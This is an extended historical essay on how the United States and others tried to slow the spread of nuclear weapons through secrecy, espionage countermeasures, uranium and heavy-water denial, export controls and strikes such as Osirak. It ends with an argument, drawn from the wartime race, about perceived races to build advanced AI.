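The secrecy held against Germany and Japan. Project leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign and found no evidence of one. When captured German physicists heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Japan stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford once, by accident, when one of the bomb-carrying balloons it had released across the Pacific struck a power line on 10 March 1945 and safety devices briefly shut the reactors down. The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. German officials had turned away from a bomb in 1942 because they thought it beyond their industry, though news of the American plants might have made them reconsider.

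The Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project. By early 1943 American agents knew that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and in 1944 the FBI found a similar channel in Chicago. Laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the army drafted some of them into harmless posts. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had stopped any substantial loss of information, according to a page declassified seventy years later and described in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

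Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Ted Hall, a young American physicist there, gave Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The physicist von Hippel writes in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that both men thought an American monopoly on the bomb was too dangerous. David Greenglass, an army sergeant at the laboratory, passed on other material through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Counterintelligence officers learned of the Los Alamos spying only after the war.

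Background checks could have caught more people with communist ties, but Groves put speed first. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay" although an army investigator suspected that Oppenheimer was still connected with the Communist Party. A stricter test would have excluded Oppenheimer, who proved indispensable as the project's director. Compartmentalization gave little protection against a spy like Fuchs, whose own work was central to the bomb's design. It did limit what he could betray, since he seems to have known little about how to produce plutonium.

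Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. The Soviet designers feared execution if their first test failed, so they copied the Nagasaki design before trying their own, and tested the copy in August 1949. But they still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. They also had to measure the properties of their own materials, because even Soviet solder and washers differed from American ones. The detail about solder and washers comes from the historian Michael Gordin, as cited in a set of reviews of Wellerstein's work (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). Two of the reviewers, Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, accept Wellerstein's view that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward only a little, if at all.

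Withholding papers on fission kept measurements from foreign physicists, but the sudden lack of publications could also reveal that the work was important. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched the foreign journals in a university library for reactions to his discovery about uranium. He found almost nothing on fission, and the best-known American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on it. Flerov guessed that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

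Others could draw similar conclusions without spies. Seven Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak. The visitors, somewhat annoyed, said they had worked it out themselves.

### The Smyth Report draws a line

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth wanted citizens to have the facts they needed to judge nuclear policy, though Groves wanted the report to set a clear limit on what returning scientists could say. His foreword threatened anyone who disclosed more with prosecution under the Espionage Act. British officials, whose consent the Quebec Agreement required, resisted publication at a meeting on 2 August, and Truman approved it only after both bombs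 had fallen.

*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) uses Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer to trace what was cut from the report. The report kept basic nuclear physics but omitted practical work on the weapon, including all mention of implosion. It also omitted the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry, because Groves reasoned that an ordinary scientist could not do such work without materials that only the project had. The final text gives Hanford two paragraphs. But Groves asked for more people to be named, since he feared that scientists who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets to claim it.

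The choice was sensible because any good physicist could work out the principles, while the engineering had taken years of trial and error. But the report also revealed which ways of making fissile material had worked, and critics at the time thought this outline more useful to a rival than the missing details. A country that knew which routes led to a bomb could avoid years of work on the others. Soviet scientists read the Russian translation closely. Smyth had not mentioned implosion. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had not worked on the bomb included a passage on it in a book they wrote from the report in 1946, and officials persuaded them to drop the passage.

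One attempt to withdraw information after publication drew attention to it. The August edition, of about a thousand copies, included a sentence disclosing that unforeseen "poisoning" had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Poisoning is the build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Groves had considered the point a borderline secret, and someone had removed the sentence by the time Princeton University Press published its edition in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they restored the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the texts in 1948 and concluded that Soviet readers had checked the editions against each other and that the secret was certainly lost. Anyone building a large reactor now had a warning to allow for the effect.

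Groves also needed a way to release individual documents. In November 1945 a committee of senior project scientists, chaired by the physicist Richard Tolman, wrote a classified report on declassification, with rules that distinguished between degrees of danger.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress replaced these wartime arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Physicists had campaigned against an earlier bill that would have left the army in control, and the Act instead gave control to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The government would own all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it, so a private company could not build its own reactor for power. A joint committee of Congress would oversee the work.

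The scientists had much less success on secrecy. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators stiffened the penalties for disclosure. They also created a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death.

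Government information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers later called it "born secret". On its face, the law covered a private citizen who had never seen a government document and worked everything out alone.

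The AEC soon found the definition hard to administer. Censoring an article confirmed that it contained real secrets, and approving one vouched for its contents, so the AEC usually declined to comment. In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe, who was scrupulous about classified material, wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. The AEC insisted that the magazine destroy several thousand copies and the printing plates. Bernstein explains that it objected mainly because someone of Bethe's standing had written the article.

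### Britain shut out

The Act also ended most sharing with Britain. It barred the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Few of the legislators who voted for this knew about the Quebec Agreement, which the two governments had kept secret.

Relations between the United States and Britain were already failing. In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers had signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, describes how the agreement broke down. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials worried about putting such knowledge in a country so exposed to attack. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued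 that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was owed the information. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science and had never agreed to help build a plutonium plant.

A new understanding in January 1948 allowed exchanges in nine areas, though the 1946 Act kept them narrow. With help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation on weapons in 1958. The break in cooperation had strained the alliance for twelve years but had not stopped Britain from building a bomb.

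### Power stations and the end of the AEC

By 1953 President Eisenhower wanted to promote civilian nuclear energy at home and among friendly countries, a policy he called Atoms for Peace. A revised Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and made it easier to share information abroad. The AEC released so many studies for a conference in Geneva in 1955 that the proceedings filled sixteen volumes, and those of a second conference in 1958 filled thirty-three. Research on controlled fusion, which had been secret, became public at the second conference. Bernstein, who had a security clearance at the time, thought the Americans had more to learn from the Russians than the other way round.

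The AEC kept the Restricted Data category, however, and private industry made it harder to apply. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for patents on a way to produce fusion with lasers. Officials told him that his ideas were classified because government weapons designers had already had the same ideas. The rules also affected foreign companies. British engineers who used American centrifuge data could not sell their technology without American permission, and in 1968 the minister of technology, Tony Benn, complained in his diary that Britain was "absolutely tied hand and foot".

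The 1954 Act also gave the AEC the conflicting duties of encouraging companies to build reactors and judging whether those reactors were safe. By the early 1970s critics accused it of playing down hazards to protect an industry it had helped to create. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while weapons and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Department also took over responsibility for Restricted Data.

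### The Progressive case

The hydrogen bomb was the hardest test of the law. Its central secret was the Teller–Ulam design, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel. Wellerstein wrote that a person could give this away "on the back of a napkin". In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost pages describing it on an overnight train to Washington. Searchers took the sleeping car apart but never found them.

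In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, explaining the design of the hydrogen bomb. He had worked out the design from encyclopedias, other public sources and conversations with scientists. The Department of Energy offered to remove the sensitive parts. The editors, who wanted a fight over secrecy, refused, and the government asked a federal court to stop the article. In March the judge, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the press for a time would be less serious than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

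Morland had stolen nothing, so the government had to argue that a citizen could create a secret by assembling public facts well. It also had to tell the court, and therefore the world, that his account was accurate enough to be dangerous. Its case weakened when Morland discovered that the AEC had already declassified the secret by mistake, according to *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021). Other amateurs were doing the same research, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by one of them, Chuck Hansen, that contained much of the same information. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," a Justice Department lawyer admitted. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

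Restricted Data remains in the law, but the withdrawal meant that no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make private thoughts secret from the moment they occur. In the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Michael Falcone argues that this fits a pattern in which officials often acted aggressively because they knew how weak their position might prove if courts examined it.

### The price of secrecy and the time it bought

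Secrecy made it harder for the government to think about its own weapons. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the AEC, left the number of assembled bombs blank in a document for the president and recited the figure from memory. In the first years after the war, most officers planning an atomic attack did not know how many bombs they would have, so they could not tell whether their plans were possible. In 1951 the congressional committee overseeing the programme wanted to know the number, types and locations of the weapons, which it had a legal right to know. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, had already refused its request on security grounds.

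The United States had few nuclear weapons in 1947, and hiding that may have helped its diplomacy. But the secrecy also kept the people responsible for budgets and strategy from checking one another's assumptions. In 2010 the Pentagon published the size of its stockpile at the time, a little over 5,000 warheads, and Roebke writes that few people noticed.

Secrecy also harmed people outside the government. The FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in under two years, and many left-wing physicists lost their jobs or clearances. The AEC suppressed records of doctors injecting terminally ill patients with plutonium, and played down radiation's harm to Pacific islanders. Secrecy also made spies harder to prosecute. American codebreakers had read Soviet messages bearing on the Rosenberg case, but prosecutors could not use them in court without exposing the codebreaking. American officials had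 not told Truman about the codebreaking, although Soviet agents had already reported it to Moscow.

Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), the fullest history of the subject, concludes that the value of nuclear secrets "appears overblown". He thinks export controls, diplomacy and treaties have done more to slow the spread of weapons. Elsewhere he has said that the government could abolish nuclear secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous, and has called the system at best "security theatre". Bernstein agrees that the information has long been in circulation and that fissile material is much harder to get.

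That is a reasonable judgment about the present, but it does not settle how useful secrecy was in 1945, before decades of leaks and declassification. Britain lost most American help in 1946 and still had a bomb six years later, but its scientists had learned a lot at Los Alamos, and a country without that experience might have needed longer. Designs for making fissile material have also helped states that could not easily produce their own. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on centrifuge plans that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole from a Dutch contractor. The evidence suggests that secrecy delayed a capable industrial state by a few years at most, and perhaps longer for a weaker one that could neither steal the technology nor buy it.

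Despite his sharper phrases, Wellerstein admits in the book that after long study he still does not know whether nuclear secrecy works. Lebovic and Mistry find this unsatisfying from someone who knows the system so well. They also think he treats nuclear secrets as too separate from other military secrets, since officials were hiding technology such as bombsights before anyone knew that an atomic bomb would work. Jonathan Hunt, another reviewer, finds him too harsh on Lilienthal, who tried to open the system under a suspicious Congress. Wellerstein replies that Lilienthal's ideals are close to his own, and that he wrote mainly to explain how the censors thought because plenty of critics had already addressed the harms of secrecy.

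The most important disagreement is about whether the United States had an alternative to secrecy. Lebovic and Mistry argue that trying to keep the bomb secret damaged relations with Moscow and helped create the hostile world that secrecy was supposed to guard against. They criticize Wellerstein for assuming, without much argument, that no workable system of international control was available in the 1940s. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduces the reviews, sides with Wellerstein. She writes that Stalin had his own reasons for secrecy, and that the scientists building his bomb were loyal to the regime and determined not to fall behind.

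## Cutting off uranium, equipment and exports

While General Groves was keeping the bomb's design secret, he was also buying up the uranium that any other country would need to build one. This approach is called denial. A government withholds the materials or machines its rivals need, by buying them first, refusing to export them or destroying them. Uranium looked well suited to denial. A plutonium programme needed hundreds of tonnes of it, and most people believed it was rare. Before the war, industry had used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had prospected for it, as the historian Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

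### The Combined Development Trust

Groves started with a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and to thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into a fissile form of uranium. To keep Congress from noticing, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

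The most valuable source of uranium was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944) sets out the terms of the deal for its ore. Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (roughly 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, with more than twice as much uranium as the American plutonium programme had used. Britain and the United States would also have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium for ten years after the delivery contract ended. In return, they would help reopen the mine and give Belgium a fair share in any commercial power they produced from the ore.

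Ord estimates that the two countries controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Groves (1945) gives a figure of 97 percent in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter of 3 December. Gordin applies this figure to all the world's known uranium, but Groves meant only the output of countries that were already mining it. Groves put the Trust's countries' share at only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He saw "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium. He also warned of a trend towards nationalising uranium, according to minutes published by the US State Department.

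### Why Groves expected a long monopoly

Groves still thought the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb. In September 1945 he estimated that building one would take the Soviets seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

Groves was also relying on American industrialists, who had told him that Soviet industry was hopeless, as Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, shows from the records. An official at DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, recalled Soviet workers letting machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant.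 The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the DuPont estimate was the relevant one, and it was far closer to the actual time than Groves's twenty years.

Many physicists made better estimates than Groves. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in five years. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, unlike most outsiders, knew about the uranium monopoly, and he had faced the practical difficulties himself. Gordin thinks he was right about what would slow the Soviets most, including the shortage of uranium, but Groves had not allowed for what Stalin would make people do to overcome it.

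### Where the Soviet Union found uranium

The Soviet Union really was short of uranium. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that the main Soviet atomic laboratory had access to only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The known deposits were mostly scattered across Central Asia. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that ore from one mine there contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide. The high-grade ore under American control was at least half uranium.

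In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered a few hundred pounds of uranium compounds from American companies. Officials refused, but Groves had them approve the order and let the uranium go to Moscow, because a refusal would have given the Soviets a hint of the American project. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

Much more uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 Soviet physicists in secret-police uniforms searched in and around Berlin for equipment, scientists and uranium, much as the American Alsos mission was doing further west. American bombers had already hit the main German uranium works at Oranienburg, at Groves's request, to keep it out of Soviet hands, but nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide survived. Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that another stock was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns with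 that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium in barrels at a tannery.

The search brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, believed this had saved a year. The first Soviet experimental reactor held 46 tons of uranium and the first production reactor 150 tons, so the German stock was enough to start both. Germany had acquired some of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, which was also the Trust's main source.

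The Soviet Union then secured mines in Central Europe. In a secret treaty of 23 November 1945, Czechoslovakia agreed to sell the Soviet Union all the uranium from the mines at Jáchymov. The terms resembled the Belgian agreement, and Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, suspects that Soviet officials copied it, since their spies kept them well informed. The richest deposits in Europe were across the border in Saxony, but nobody knew about them in August 1945. Groves's letter listed China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where new uranium might turn up, but not Saxony. The Saxon mining company, Wismut, dates its first production to April 1946 and had around 200,000 employees by 1950–51. According to Wismut's history, local uranium supplied the first Soviet bomb. Oleynikov gives more weight to the stock seized in 1945, which made up most of the early reactor fuel.

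Groves had written that the Soviets probably could not use their own poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin did disregard them. The secret police put labour-camp prisoners to work in Soviet uranium mines, and in 1948 nearly half the 7,966 workers at Jáchymov were German prisoners of war.

### How the ore estimate misled the CIA

American intelligence missed most of this, although it had a good clue. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the works was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no other use could explain such quantities. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the monthly shipment would have been enough to produce as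 much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

CIA analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But an estimate based on prewar geology put Soviet ore reserves too low to support such reactors. The analysts trusted the estimate and concluded in June 1947 that the programme was going badly. They also assumed that Western limits on equipment exports were working. Steury dates those limits to April 1946 and attributes them to COCOM, the Western export control committee, though COCOM was not founded until 1949.

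In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. His memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948), raised the number of bombs the Soviets might build but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. Another American estimate, held by the National Security Archive, identified heavy water as the limiting factor because there were not even rumours of Soviet reactor-grade graphite. In fact, a graphite reactor had been running in Moscow since December 1946.

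The CIA repeated its 1953 date on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later.

### Norwegian heavy water

During the war the Allies had also tried to cut off Germany's supplies by force. Once the German army had given up on graphite, its physicists depended on heavy water. The Norsk Hydro works at Vemork, Norway, was the only plant in Europe that made it in quantity. France acted first, removing 185 kg in early 1940, shortly before Germany invaded Norway.

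A British attempt to destroy the plant in November 1942 failed when the gliders carrying the engineers crashed. Forty-one men died, some of them killed by the Gestapo. On the night of 27 February 1943, nine Norwegian commandos got into the plant and used explosives to destroy its heavy-water equipment and about 500 kg of heavy water. The Germans had it running again within six months. Hydro's *1943* recounts that 140 American bombers attacked that November, killing many people, and that the Germans then gave up production there. They tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, but on 20 February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn.

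Cutting off heavy water worked because Germany had no good substitute for it. *An Early History of Heavy Water* describes the whole German programme as centred on Norwegian heavy water and a small amount of unenriched uranium. But the raids probably stopped a reactor rather than a bomb. Speer had decided against a full bomb programme before the first raid, and a small experimental reactor would have fallen far short of the plutonium works at Hanford.

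### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq had no bomb ten years later, and supporters of preventive strikes often credit the raid.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the strike caused a substantial delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors would also have had opportunities to notice if Iraq had tried to make it.

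Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was grossly inefficient, but it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

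Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with the reactor intact. If he was going to seek a bomb anyway, Israel closed off one route and may have set him back some years. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that he had no weapons programme in 1981, the raid probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Her evidence on how the programme began is hard to dismiss, though nobody can know whether Saddam would have started one later without the raid.

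The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Such attacks are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so there are few other cases to compare. The Allies could attack Vemork repeatedly because they were at war with Germany and had people nearby to tell them what was happening, whereas Israel struck Osirak once and knew much less about what Iraq did next.

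### Trigger lists and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

By the 1970s several countries were selling reactors, so cutting off a country's supply required their cooperation. The NPT allows its members to export nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to process or produce it, only under international inspection, but it does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of suppliers began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the rule covered. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its first list in 1974. Diplomats call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for inspection.

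That May, India had shown the need for tighter rules when it exploded a nuclear device it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but it had not joined the NPT and no inspectors monitored the reactor.

France was also outside the treaty and therefore outside the Zangger Committee. In 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, met in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, added a promise to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. Members promised this because a country with such a plant could quickly turn to making weapons even if it had accepted inspections.

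Iraq exposed another gap. After 1991, inspectors learned that it had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned. Iraq had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial equipment. In 1992 the Group added a second list for dual-use technology, meaning items with both peaceful and military uses, such as precision machine tools and special steels. It also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection. The Group now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 members exempted India from the inspection rule, even though India's 1974 nuclear test had led to the Group's creation.

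### The Khan network and the small centrifuge

Abdul Qadeer Khan found a way around the export control lists soon after he left the Netherlands for Pakistan in 1975. With the stolen centrifuge plans, Pakistan needed to buy only parts, not a whole enrichment plant. European companies sold it those parts, often legally, because the early lists concentrated on complete nuclear equipment. One British firm supplied inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, before Britain added them to its control list.

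From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge designs or parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using front companies in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no control over a private network that made the parts in countries outside its membership. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya abandoned its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

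The centrifuge made Khan's business possible. Ord describes the changes that made it practical after the war as fairly minor, such as spinning the rotor on a needle and using loose bearings with damping. Gernot Zippe helped develop them after the Soviets took him from a prisoner-of-war camp to run centrifuge experiments on the Black Sea, and he rebuilt the design in the West after his release. A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year now fits in an ordinary factory building and uses little electricity.

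But buyers also needed engineers who could run the centrifuges, and Libya lacked them. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges and had weapon design documents from Khan, yet it gave up its weapons program without having produced enriched uranium for a bomb.

### What the statistics show about nuclear help

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tests whether foreign help with civilian nuclear technology makes a bomb more likely, using more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Using regression to allow for other influences, Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced military threats.

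Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) separates ordinary civilian help from sensitive help, meaning fissile material, weapon designs, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found that sensitive help, but not ordinary civilian help, raised a country's chance of getting the bomb. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can safely sell power reactors as long as they hold back a short list of dangerous items.

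Nicholas Miller reached a similar conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argued that a power programme gives a country skills it could use for weapons, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. His earlier paper, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argued that American sanctions since the late 1970s rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way and worked mainly by discouraging countries from starting one.

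All these results rest on very few weapons programmes. They are also hard to interpret because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help first, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was. Kroenig's finding is easier to believe than the others because giving a country an enrichment plant directly removes its need to build one.

### How much time denial buys

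The Soviet case gives the clearest measure of how long cutting off uranium can delay a bomb. If Kurchatov was right that 300 tons of captured uranium saved the Soviet program a year, a tighter blockade might have delayed its first bomb from 1949 to about 1950, and perhaps somewhat longer if the Soviets had also lacked the mines of Central Europe. That is far less than the twenty years Groves hoped for.

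In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Export controls tightened over the same period, so they may explain part of the difference. Hymans mainly blames bad management by governments that bullied their own scientists. The later countries were also poorer on the whole, and some gave up under American pressure. The ten extra years are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the delay that export controls caused.

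Uranium ore was a poor chokepoint because, as Ord points out, low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run. The Trust could make uranium expensive for the Soviet Union but could not stop it from getting any. Heavy water was a better chokepoint against Germany, because a single plant made nearly all of it and Germany could not get enough pure graphite to use instead. The Soviet Union could get enough graphite, so heavy water was not a chokepoint there. Centrifuge parts are somewhere in between. A few, such as rotors of very strong steel, are hard to make, but many workshops can learn to make them.

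The best chokepoints are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear bomb needs kilograms of one or the other, and neither can be mined. A country that cannot buy or steal them has to build a plant to make them, and centrifuges have made uranium enrichment plants much easier to hide.

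## Decisions to race, to use the bomb and to build the hydrogen bomb

Governments used secrecy and denial to slow other countries down. The people running the American programme also had several chances between 1939 and 1952 to slow or limit their own work. Their choices depended largely on what they believed about a rival and on who was allowed to decide.

### The fear of a German bomb

On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed the letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had written. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprints the full text in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though perhaps too heavy for an aeroplane. He had little evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked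 at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein asked only for a trusted go-between, money for university laboratories and attention to the supply of uranium, not for Roosevelt to build a bomb.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) proposed building an atomic bomb. They said they had no information that anyone else was working on the idea, but the data were all in print, so Germany might be. They thought that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. Because separating the uranium would take months, Britain could not wait to start until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They doubted that Britain should ever use its own, because the radioactivity would kill many civilians. To check on the Germans, they suggested looking for unusual purchases of uranium and finding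 out what Klaus Clusius was doing, since the Munich professor had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

The MAUD committee, which took up their idea, began "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941). By July 1941 its members expected that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They also gave a reason for going ahead that did not depend on Germany. Even if the war ended first, they wrote, the effort would not be wasted, since no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

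In Washington, Lyman Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence about the British results. The two men then pressed for a much larger American effort. When Vannevar Bush took the MAUD findings to Roosevelt, the president gave nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials. Bush told the scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss policy. Ord considers excluding them from policy a large mistake, because they did much of the best early thinking about what the bomb would mean.

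### What Germany had decided

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that the Germans, if they knew what the Americans knew, should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started sooner. The assumption also supported his case for speeding up the American programme.

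Germany was already moving away from building a bomb. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, the physicist who advised the army on uranium research, told the institutes involved that the work could continue only if it was certain to find a use in the foreseeable future. Reed recounts that at a conference on 16 December the army decided to cut its funding and give up control of the project. The review that winter concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the war, according to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). Heisenberg's meeting with Speer in June 1942, which many accounts treat as the turning point, only confirmed the earlier decision, according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*.

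*Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) argues that the German physicists were running a weapons programme, which Heisenberg's defenders deny, and that they knew what they were doing, which his critics deny. But they thought neither Germany nor its enemies could build a bomb during the war. Each side wrongly assumed that the other had reached the same conclusion about whether a wartime bomb was feasible.

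### Was the race a mistake?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022), a researcher on catastrophic risks, uses this episode to warn people who might one day think they are in a race to build advanced AI. He argues that the scientists who called for the bomb, and then built it, did so because they believed they were racing Hitler, but none of America's rivals had a serious programme during the war. Without the scientists' advocacy, the United States would probably not have made such an effort in wartime, and it would have found the expense harder to justify in peacetime. Belfield concludes that the scientists' main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. A bomb that arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953 might have been easier to control.

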